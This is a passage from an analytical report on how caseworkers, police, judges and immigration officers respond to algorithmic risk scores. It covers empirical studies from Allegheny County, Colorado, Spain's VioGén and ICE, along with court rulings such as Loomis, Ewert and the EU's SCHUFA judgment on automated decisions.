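Studies with weaker designs tend to report larger effects than the Dane County trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 observational studies of risk tools in bail, sentencing and other decisions. Incarceration and reoffending were both lower where courts used the tools, with odds ratios of 0.63 and 0.85 respectively. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but an odds ratio of 0.63 would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. The result deserves less weight because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider effort to reduce jail populations, which could account for some of the drop in incarceration.

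A 2024 review of 21 articles by Lawson and colleagues found little evidence that the tools worsen racial or ethnic disparities, but also few high-quality studies. That finding warrants caution because, in Kentucky and New York, disparities arose mainly when judges departed from the recommendation.

Laboratory experiments also point to modest effects. In one, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people with advice made better predictions than people without it, but worse ones than the algorithm alone.

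Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed selected studies, mostly American, and did not search the literature exhaustively. Their conclusion that the tools have had at most modest effects is still well supported, because it holds in both the randomised trial and the better observational studies.

Their finding of no over-reliance needs more careful interpretation. It rests on frequent overrides and on the tool's declining influence in Virginia, but a judge who often overrides the tool could still scrutinise every recommendation to detain and accept recommendations to release without question. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges accepted 88% of recommendations to release. Unlike the radiology experiment, the study didn't test them with recommendations known to be wrong.

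## Child protection, domestic violence policing and immigration detention: how staff respond to scores

The bail studies could not test properly for automation bias because nobody knew which recommendations were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a test possible in child protection. From August 2016 to December 2017, hotline staff there sometimes saw risk scores that differed from the ones their tool should have produced.

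### What call screeners in Allegheny County see

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a hotline caseworker takes the call and looks up the family's records. The law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those alleging bodily injury or sexual abuse. For most others, the caseworker recommends investigating the family or closing the report, and then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A supervisor reads the report, sees the score and makes the final decision.

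The tool's first version, which the county used until November 2018, combined two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if staff investigated. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff didn't investigate. Both used records of earlier child welfare cases, crime, public benefits and mental health treatment, and both scored every child from 1 to 20.

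Child welfare staff saw only the highest of the scores given to the children in a report. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one child scores 1 for risk of a new report and 15 for risk of foster care, and a sibling scores 10 and 3. The screen shows 15, with a "high risk" label. A foster care score of 18 or more displayed "mandatory screen-in", meaning that staff had to investigate. The flag was still advisory in practice, because a supervisor could close the report after documenting the reasons.

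### Did screeners follow the wrong scores?

The fault made the county's database return zeros for some facts about a family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the correct ones, which the county calculated later. Its data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 on which staff were free to decide.

Screeners did not simply follow the tool, because they investigated families with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether the score was right. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the rest. When a family should have had a mandatory flag, the displayed score made little difference to how likely staff were to investigate, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

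The investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners had judged these cases well. Among the families they visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a child welfare case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Since they investigated only about 45% of all reports, the flag may have caused some needless investigations. But most of the errors were small, so many of the wrongly flagged families would probably have had fairly high scores anyway.

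Screeners did take the tool into account. They investigated 71% of families with a mandatory flag, up from 58% of those who would have had one before the tool was introduced. The rate jumped in the month the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no other change in policy or in the calls to explain it. The overall share of reports that staff investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county can carry out only a limited number of investigations.

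These results are encouraging, but they come from an error that was unusually easy to catch. If the model counted a family's five earlier reports as zero, a caseworker could still see all five in the database. It would be harder to notice an error in how the model weighted correct data.

The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline workers, gives some reason for concern. Less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had previously made decisions without scores. The newer workers weren't necessarily wrong, since the senior workers investigated far more families with the same score, and some of those extra investigations may have been unnecessary.

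### Racial gaps with and without screeners' discretion

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if Allegheny County had let the tool decide. Their hypothetical rule was to investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. The county gave them better data after they had written the paper, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated everything in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The corrected shares of children in investigated families are below.

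| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool (January 2015 to July 2016) | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool (August 2016 to May 2018) | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Hypothetical rule that follows the score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The racial gap in investigations hardly changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 points with it. Both papers conclude that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity, which is true compared with the hypothetical rule, but the county never used that rule. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, widened the racial gap when they departed from recommendations.

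Under the hypothetical rule, the county would also have investigated more families than staff did. In the corrected data, the rule covers about 59% of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated 47%. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the cutoff of 15 partly because it gave roughly the same total as the staff's decisions, but the totals no longer match. If the county had investigated only the families with mandatory flags, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still wider than the staff's, but much narrower than 17.9.

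In July 2021 the researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors, who said they weighed the whole report and adjusted for things the tool leaves out. In the original data, staff rejected the rule's decision to investigate for 22% of all Black children, but they also investigated another 16% whom the rule would have left alone. Disagreement on 38% of Black children is hard to reconcile with automation bias.

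It is unclear whether staff or the tool were more accurate. The original paper found the tool ahead by 4.5 percentage points, but in the corrected data the staff were ahead by 2 points. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think either conclusion is safe. Even with correct data, the measure is hard to interpret, because a decision to investigate makes a child more likely to enter foster care, which then counts as evidence that the decision was right.

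### A trial in Colorado: better results without following the score

The Allegheny studies can't show whether giving staff the tool made children safer. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this with a randomised trial of a similar tool by the same designers. The trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022.

In that county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. After someone reads a report aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, looks up each child's score. The score runs from 1 to 20, predicts removal to foster care within two years, and comes without a recommendation. The chance of removal is under 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at 20. The screen showed no score for households in the control group, and a household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

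Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the child protection agency does not control. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool ($p = 0.046$). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though that result on its own is not quite significant at the usual 5% level ($p = 0.068$).

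The teams achieved this without following the scores. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and families with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than families with low scores. The tool did change which families the teams chose, but measuring only the agreement between scores and decisions would have missed this. Without the tool, investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited, and with it the share was 5 percentage points higher.

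Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes partly support this. With the tool, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Nearly all the reduction in harm came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

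The benefit may be smaller than estimated. Among children whose reports the teams closed, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool. Assignment to the two groups was random, so if the teams closed the cases of safer children, the children they investigated must have been at greater risk, by about 0.14 standard deviations. For harm to fall overall, the investigations would have had to offset all of that extra risk and a little more. That is possible, but a lot to expect from a visit, and a $p$-value of 0.046 leaves room for a smaller effect. The trial also found no significant change in new reports or in removals to foster care, though it was too small to detect moderate changes in removals.

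The results on race are less certain. Without the tool, staff were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, that gap mostly disappeared. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly significant narrowing of the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others, but a software problem caused that result, and the corrected estimates are not significant.

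### What caseworkers said when they disagreed with the score

Douglas County, also in Colorado, let researchers film such conversations at its meetings soon after it adopted a tool by the same designers, before the pandemic. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 reports. Some of the reports had been randomly assigned to teams that could see the score.

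Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched what they had already decided, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score. Mid-range scores frustrated caseworkers because they had to choose between investigating and closing the report. One said of a score of 12, "I don't know what that means." The screen also showed the probability of foster care at each score, which could have helped, but nobody discussed it.

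When the score contradicted their decision, caseworkers looked for faults in the tool. They often argued that it put too much weight on the past, or that it didn't account for the family already seeing a social worker. They closed one report that scored 19, reasoning that earlier concerns about drug or alcohol use had already been investigated. Some of these arguments were sound, since the tool did leave out the current allegation. But a caseworker who raises them only against unwelcome scores is practising selective adherence.

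Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team that had planned to close a report of physical abuse reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case.

These transcripts can be consistent with the hospital results from the larger county, despite the apparent conflict, because a score can change which facts a team discusses without anyone announcing a change of mind. Douglas County's teams also opened the score after their initial discussion and assessment, while teams in the larger county saw it before they deliberated. People may be harder to sway once they have committed to a decision in front of colleagues. The Douglas County staff also knew that researchers were filming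 them, which could have made them keener to show independent judgment.

### VioGén: Spanish police usually keep the rating

Police in Spain are much less likely to depart from their tool's rating. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, an officer answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. A system called VioGén turns the answers into a risk level, and each level has its own protective measures. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, police occasionally make discreet checks on women at the lowest levels, while women at the highest get an alarm button.

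AlgorithmWatch describes only upward overrides, in which officers manually raise the score if they see a greater danger. A 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. A decade later, officials gave about the same figure to The New York Times, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces.

In 2022 Lobna Hemid went to the police in Madrid. An officer went through 35 questions, and the risk assessment system, VioGén, rated her risk as low. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), quoting the Times investigation, reports that she went home with no further protection. Her husband spent that night in custody, was released the next day, and stabbed her to death seven weeks later.

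The Times found that since 2007 current or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had already assessed. A judicial review examined 98 of these killings, and VioGén had rated the risk as negligible or low in 55 of them (56%). About 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% with a low one reported further harm.

The review's 56% figure is compatible with a tool that ranks women's risk fairly well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 85,000 of 100,000 women have a negligible or low rating and 34 of them are killed, while 27 of the 15,000 women with higher ratings are killed. Women with higher ratings are then four and a half times as likely to be killed, but 56% of the deaths are among women with the lowest ratings because there are so many of them. If alarm buttons and closer police attention save lives, they also reduce the deaths among women with high ratings and make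 the tool look less accurate than it is.

The 95% figure doesn't prove automation bias either. The officer supplies the answers that produce the rating, so the two will usually agree. An officer who thinks a woman is in great danger may also answer doubtful questions in a way that raises the rating, without needing to override it. A better test would be to give independent experts the same case files and see how often they would have raised the rating. Still, a failure to override can be fatal, and people rated too low get the least police attention afterwards.

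### US immigration detention: removing the word "release"

Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used an automated tool to recommend whether people it arrests should be detained while their deportation cases proceed. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first to obtain the algorithm and publish how it works. By their count, the Department of Homeland Security was arresting as many as 500,000 migrants a year and ICE was detaining more than 350,000.

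The tool could originally recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. In 2017 officials removed the option to recommend release. The department told reporters that it made this change to match President Trump's executive order on border security, Defense One (2018) reported. After that, the tool could not recommend release even for a person with the lowest possible risk.

Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* estimates the effect of the sudden change by comparing decisions shortly before and after it, so a gradual trend towards harsher enforcement shouldn't explain the result. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Many more people now received a recommendation to detain, but officers followed these recommendations only slightly less often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered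 a release against the tool's advice.

This is some of the strongest evidence that staff act on a tool's recommendations, but it can't isolate the effect of losing the release recommendation, because ICE also changed the tool to refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Many cases that would have gone to a supervisor with no recommendation now had a recommendation to detain, and more than nine in ten cases ended up with one. An officer might therefore have detained someone because the tool no longer recommended release or because it now recommended detention.

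Officers may have been following policy rather than deferring to an algorithm. Staff learn little about an individual from a tool that never recommends release, but they can see very clearly what their superiors want. An officer who obeyed would probably have done the same if the instruction had come in a memo. Hausman's title treats the tool as a means of carrying out policy.

### Where the idea of automation bias came from

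Researchers first studied automation bias mainly in cockpits, and later in medicine and industrial control rooms. De-Arteaga and colleagues review this work and distinguish two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a pilot relies on an automatic warning instead of checking the instruments. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient doesn't need.

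By these definitions, Allegheny's screeners avoided many omission errors but were less successful at avoiding commission errors. Lobna Hemid's case looks like an omission error, but only if the officer had, or could have found, information that contradicted the rating.

The early studies may exaggerate the problem for public agencies. A pilot or radiologist is checking a present fact, such as whether an engine is on fire, and a good instrument is usually right. Screeners and judges are predicting what people will do, so even the best tool is often wrong, and staff see its mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that research on such predictions has more often found *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes. The Douglas County transcripts fit that finding better than they fit the cockpit studies, although Eiermann and colleagues found no principled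 resistance to the tool.

Two experiments tested for automation bias and selective adherence in a public-sector setting. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Automation bias, or too much trust in machines, should have led participants to follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, but they did not do so in either experiment.

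The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The bias was in which predictions participants accepted, so replacing the algorithm with an expert wouldn't have removed it.

People who trust algorithms and experts equally, and both too much, would show no automation bias in this design. The large effects in the radiology experiment don't contradict this result, because that experiment tested whether wrong advice misleads people, not whether they favour machines over human advisers.

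### When staff defer

Supervisors in Allegheny rejected about a third of the mandatory flags that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. Cheng and colleagues put the figure at 21%, using corrected scores and a longer period. Spanish police change only about 5% of ratings. After 2017, ICE's tool recommended detention in over 90% of cases and staff released people in around 5% of decisions, so they can have rejected no more than about 6% of the detention recommendations. None of these agencies varied working conditions at random, so explanations for the differences are educated guesses.

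Staff's access to independent information probably matters most. Allegheny's screeners had information from the phone call, which the tool did not use, and could check the records behind the score. Spanish officers have already put much of what they know into the questionnaire, so they have less reason to disagree with the result.

The default response to a score also matters. A VioGén rating comes with a set of protective measures, so an officer who does nothing accepts those measures. In the Colorado counties, a score of 12 had no action attached to it, and staff had to work out what it meant or ignore it. Staff can still reject a default, as supervisors in Allegheny often did with flags labelled "mandatory".

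Staff overrode scores even though they had to document their reasons. This requirement may deter some people, and it may account for part of the rise in the share of flagged families investigated, from 58% to 71%. But a supervisor who agrees with the caseworker can justify an override with a short note. The requirement is a much bigger obstacle when the supervisor is likely to follow the tool's recommendation, as ICE supervisors increasingly did.

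Rank matters when staff consider departing from a score. In Allegheny, the person with the power to override also made the final decision. ICE officers had to expect that a superior might reverse a release. At least once, a team of Douglas County caseworkers feared that "because of the score" a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a report. Junior staff have more to lose from such reversals, which could be one reason less experienced hotline workers stayed closer to the scores. They may also have less experience to weigh against the scores.

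De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. The field evidence is thinner. Douglas County's teams spent only about 12 minutes on an average report but still rejected scores freely. In the larger Colorado county, the tool helped most in discussions of 15 minutes or more. Those discussions also covered the hardest cases, so the extra time may not have caused the benefit.

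Workload can reduce deference to scores if an agency has a fixed capacity. A county that can investigate only 30% or 45% of reports can't send someone to every family with a high score, so its staff have to choose among them. By contrast, raising a VioGén rating commits the police to more protection, while leaving it unchanged adds no work that day. A busy police station might therefore accept more low ratings than a quiet one, but the published figures don't allow a comparison.

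Fear of blame could make staff more or less likely to follow a score. Laboratory studies have found that people check automated advice more carefully when they know they will have to answer for their decisions, but the effect depends on what they have to answer for. If a child dies after a caseworker closed a report with a score of 20, the score is in the file. In Douglas County, both of the decisions that changed moved towards more scrutiny after a high score. An officer who accepts a low VioGén rating can point to the software if a woman is later killed, much as Kentucky's judges could point to the legislature, but an officer who lowered a high rating could not.

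## When the law treats an advisory score as the decision

VioGén and Alabama's 2020 parole worksheet are both officially advisory, but Spanish police keep about 95% of VioGén's ratings, while Alabama's parole board turned down most of the people its worksheet favoured. In the leading American case, a score's advisory status was enough to make its use at sentencing lawful. Under European law, how people use a score matters more than its advisory status, and producing the score can count as the decision if others nearly always follow it.

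### Wisconsin: lawful if the score is not "determinative"

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to be used to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

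The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

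His main complaint was that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy, because Northpointe kept its method a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the scores, and could bring other evidence against the result. That would let a defendant correct an error in the number of arrests, but it wouldn't help him argue that COMPAS gives arrests too much weight.

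Loomis also argued that he was entitled to an individualized sentence but that COMPAS predicts how groups behave. The justices agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem. But they thought a score considered alongside other facts gives the judge a fuller picture of the individual. They noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases.

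Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS takes gender into account. The court held that this makes the scores more accurate, and that he hadn't shown that the judge relied on gender. He hadn't brought an equal protection claim, so the court didn't rule on one.

The justices then barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges may use the scores to divert low-risk people from prison, to set conditions of supervision, and to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community, as long as the score isn't the deciding factor.

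These limits are hard to reconcile with the permitted uses, because a judge who concludes, partly from a high score, that a defendant can't be supervised safely in the community has usually also decided to imprison him.

Reports with COMPAS scores must now list the limits and five warnings:

- The company has kept its method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
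- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares people with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs continual checking.
- Its designers meant it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The warnings give judges reasons to be careful but no guidance on how to act on them. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate the risk of minority offenders doesn't learn whether to discount a Black defendant's score, or by how much.

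### Proving how much weight a judge gave a score

Under Wisconsin law, a defendant who says that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Loomis could point out that the judge had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. But at a later hearing the judge said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer had also conceded that he wouldn't have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

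The judge was in a poor position to know whether his statement about the scores' influence was true, because he couldn't go back and sentence Loomis without having seen them. He may have been sincere, but judges can be wrong about what drives their decisions, as the 1975 bail study suggested. He also said the scores reinforced his other findings, and a score that makes a judge surer of a harsh sentence could affect the sentence.

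Better data wouldn't necessarily help an individual defendant. In Virginia, people just above the tool's cut-off were about 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it. Suppose judges incarcerated 80 of every 100 people just above the cut-off and 74 of every 100 just below. Then about 6 of those 80 were incarcerated because of the score. Nobody can tell which 6, and each of the 80 has only about a 1 in 13 chance of being one of them. None of them could prove by clear and convincing evidence that the score changed their sentence, even though it did for about 6 of them.

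The court's approach has a practical defence. Judges weigh many things at sentencing, and the effect of a defendant's demeanour or a victim's statement is just as hard to isolate as the effect of a score. If any mention of a score were enough to overturn a sentence, judges could keep reading scores but stop mentioning them.

Two justices wanted more clarity. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The distinction is sensible in principle, but a transcript will rarely show whether a judge considered the score or relied on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She thought the court itself hadn't understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked at oral argument how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

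Judges must explain which factors other than the risk score independently support the sentence. New York's commissioners, by contrast, must explain departures from a low score, which encourages them to follow it because rejecting it means more writing. Under either duty, a judge or commissioner can still decide first and find the reasons afterwards.

Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the Wisconsin court had failed to protect due process rights. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017 (Wikipedia, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*), so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

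### Canada: a duty to check the tool, whatever its weight

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences. He challenged five psychological and risk assessment tools that the federal prison service had used on him, including the Static-99, which Alabama's parole board also uses. The tools' developers had tested them mostly on people who weren't Indigenous.

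In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken a statute requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. They reached this conclusion even though Ewert's risk scores were only one factor in staff decisions about his security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the five tools that produced the scores might not work for Indigenous prisoners. It had studied other tools for this problem and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but had done no research on these five.

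Ewert didn't have to prove that his scores were wrong or that they had changed any decision. He could hardly have proved the scores wrong, because his own expert witness couldn't say whether the cultural bias was slight or severe. His claims under Canada's constitution failed because of that gap in the evidence. To win them, he needed to show, for example, that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

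The government argued that the statute only required staff to record scores correctly. It also said that "accuracy" was the wrong word for a statistical tool, which can only predict more or less well. The majority answered that the service valued these tools because researchers could validate them, which was a reason to validate them. Two judges dissented on this point. They read the statute as a rule about record-keeping and thought prisoners should instead challenge particular decisions through ordinary judicial review.

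Ewert's victory was narrow. The court declared that the service had breached its duty and would have to do the research if it wanted to keep using the tools, but it didn't reverse any decision about his security level or parole. The ruling also depends on the wording of one Canadian statute. Still, it avoids the weakest part of the Wisconsin approach, because a prisoner can show that an agency used a score much more easily than he can show how the score affected a decision. The Wisconsin court also faced a tool that nobody had properly validated for the people concerned, but it required only a warning on the report.

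### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

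Read literally, the word "solely" would exclude most advisory scores, because a person signs the final decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, similarly argued that its customers made the actual decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving a poor report about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what the report was based on, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

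The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's software fully automates that calculation. The score also affects people significantly, because the German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

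This applies the test of automation to the credit bureau rather than the bank. SCHUFA can no longer defend itself by pointing to the bank employee who signs the refusal if that employee in practice follows the score.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If the law counted only the bank's refusal as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

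The judges set no percentage for "draws strongly". A law firm's comment, Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, raises the question of what the phrase means in practice.

### A lender that follows the score and a board that doesn't

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have a low credit score. It refuses 190 of those 200 (95%) and 80 of the other 800 (10%). This looks much like the SCHUFA case, and the score would almost certainly count as a decision.

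The lender might argue that the score caused only 70 of the 190 refusals, because many low scorers also had low incomes and it would have refused 120 of them without any score. But the CJEU's reasoning rests on how often banks refuse low scorers, not on an estimate of what they would have done without the score. As applied so far, the test is therefore closer to measuring how often decisions match the score than how often the score changes them.

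In fiscal 2025, Alabama's parole board denied parole to 115 of the 118 applicants in the highest risk category, or 97%. That is as strict as the banks were with low scorers. But the board also denied 74% of low-risk applicants, and a board that denies nearly everyone will appear to follow unfavourable scores even if it ignores them.

Comparing refusal rates at both ends of the scale is more informative. The gap is 85 percentage points for the lender and 23 for the board. A narrow gap is good evidence against heavy reliance on the score, though a wide one doesn't prove that the score influenced decisions.

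The agreement rate would be a worse guide. It roughly doubled, to 87%, after Alabama's board adopted a stricter worksheet, though the board continued to parole about a fifth of applicants. A court that relied on this rate would conclude that the board had begun to defer to its scores.

A parole board in an EU country would probably fall under a separate directive on police and criminal justice data. Article 11 of that directive similarly bans solely automated decisions, but the SCHUFA judgment interprets the GDPR, so its "draws strongly" test may not apply. Louisiana's binding rule would be easier to classify as a solely automated decision, because a moderate rating alone rules out parole. An EU country could authorise such a rule by law, but only if prisoners could obtain human intervention.

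### What counts as real human involvement

Regulators were already examining this question before 2023. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) reviews several of their decisions. In 2021, a Portuguese university planned to use exam software that would watch students through their webcams and score the likelihood of cheating. Professors would decide whether to investigate. Portugal's data protection authority rejected the argument that this kept humans in charge. It reasoned that the professors had no guidance on what the scores meant, so they would probably confirm them as a rule. This was a prediction, since the university had only proposed the software.

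Spain's authority reached the opposite result for CaixaBank. It found that Article 22 didn't apply because employees used customer profiles but made their own judgments about credit and prices. It still fined the bank €6 million for other breaches, including telling customers too little about the profiles. In 2022 it also cleared the dating app Grindr, where staff looked at automated warnings before blocking accounts. Mike doubts that such a case would be so simple now, because moderators who handle huge volumes of content may have no real opportunity to disagree with the software.

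He also cites a stricter test from the legal scholar Sarra, under which an organisation would have to show that a person materially intervened in the individual case, in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this test is too strict. A loan officer who spends an hour on a file and ends up agreeing with the score has altered nothing, even though her review was genuine. The important thing is whether she would have rejected a bad score, which can't be determined from one file.

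Austria has had a longer dispute over AMAS, a scoring system that its public employment service developed to help advisers estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. A lower court first found the system lawful. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, overturned that judgment two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, and the lower court had to reconsider the case.

On September 1, 2025, the lower court again found AMAS lawful because advisers kept full authority over the decision, as Eurofound's *Austrian court (BVwG) rules public employment service (AMS) algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* describes evidence that advisers were trained to make their own assessments, always interviewed the job seeker first, and could correct a score, and that the system could not overwrite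 the correction.

These safeguards are better than those the Portuguese professors had, but they show only that advisers could disagree with the score. Spanish officers can also raise a VioGén rating, and they seldom do. Monitoring to detect advisers who routinely accept the scores would reveal more. NEGZ's slides on the advisers' system, *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), list this safeguard, along with a duty to discuss the score with the job seeker and record any disagreement.

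Credit scores have been harder to defend. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled on a complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. It applied the SCHUFA test and found the automated scoring unlawful, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*.

### The right to an explanation

If a score counts as an automated decision, the person has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A case about a mobile phone contract settled much of what this means. An Austrian operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025).

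The judgment of February 27, 2025 requires the explanation to enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the "procedure and principles" it used, so that she can tell which of her data mattered. It can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) explains that the company must take that claim to an authority or court, which will weigh both sides' interests. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling against another credit agency, on a 2018 complaint, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

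A useful explanation needs more than a list of inputs. Mike describes a 2022 case in which Sweden's regulator fined Klarna, a bank, partly because its privacy notice listed the types of data it used but not the circumstances that would always lead to a refusal. Loomis could check 21 answers but had no account of how COMPAS weighed them. The Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract because of her score thus had a stronger right to understand it than Loomis, whose score a judge cited when sending him to prison.

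The right to an explanation may depend on how heavily others rely on the score. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) linked the two in its decision of June 11. Mike notes that national courts differ on whether people can claim an explanation when Article 22 doesn't apply. Where they can't, an organisation whose staff often depart from a score may owe the people it scores less of an explanation.

Overall refusal rates can be especially misleading when there is selective adherence, meaning that decision-makers follow the score more closely for some groups than for others. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have low scores, and 100 of them belong to a minority group. A lender refuses 95 of those 100, but only 450 of the other 900. Its overall refusal rate for low scorers is about 55%, which is weak evidence that it draws strongly on the score. Yet a low score is nearly decisive for minority applicants,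 and a court would miss this unless it looked at the groups separately.

### The EU's AI Act

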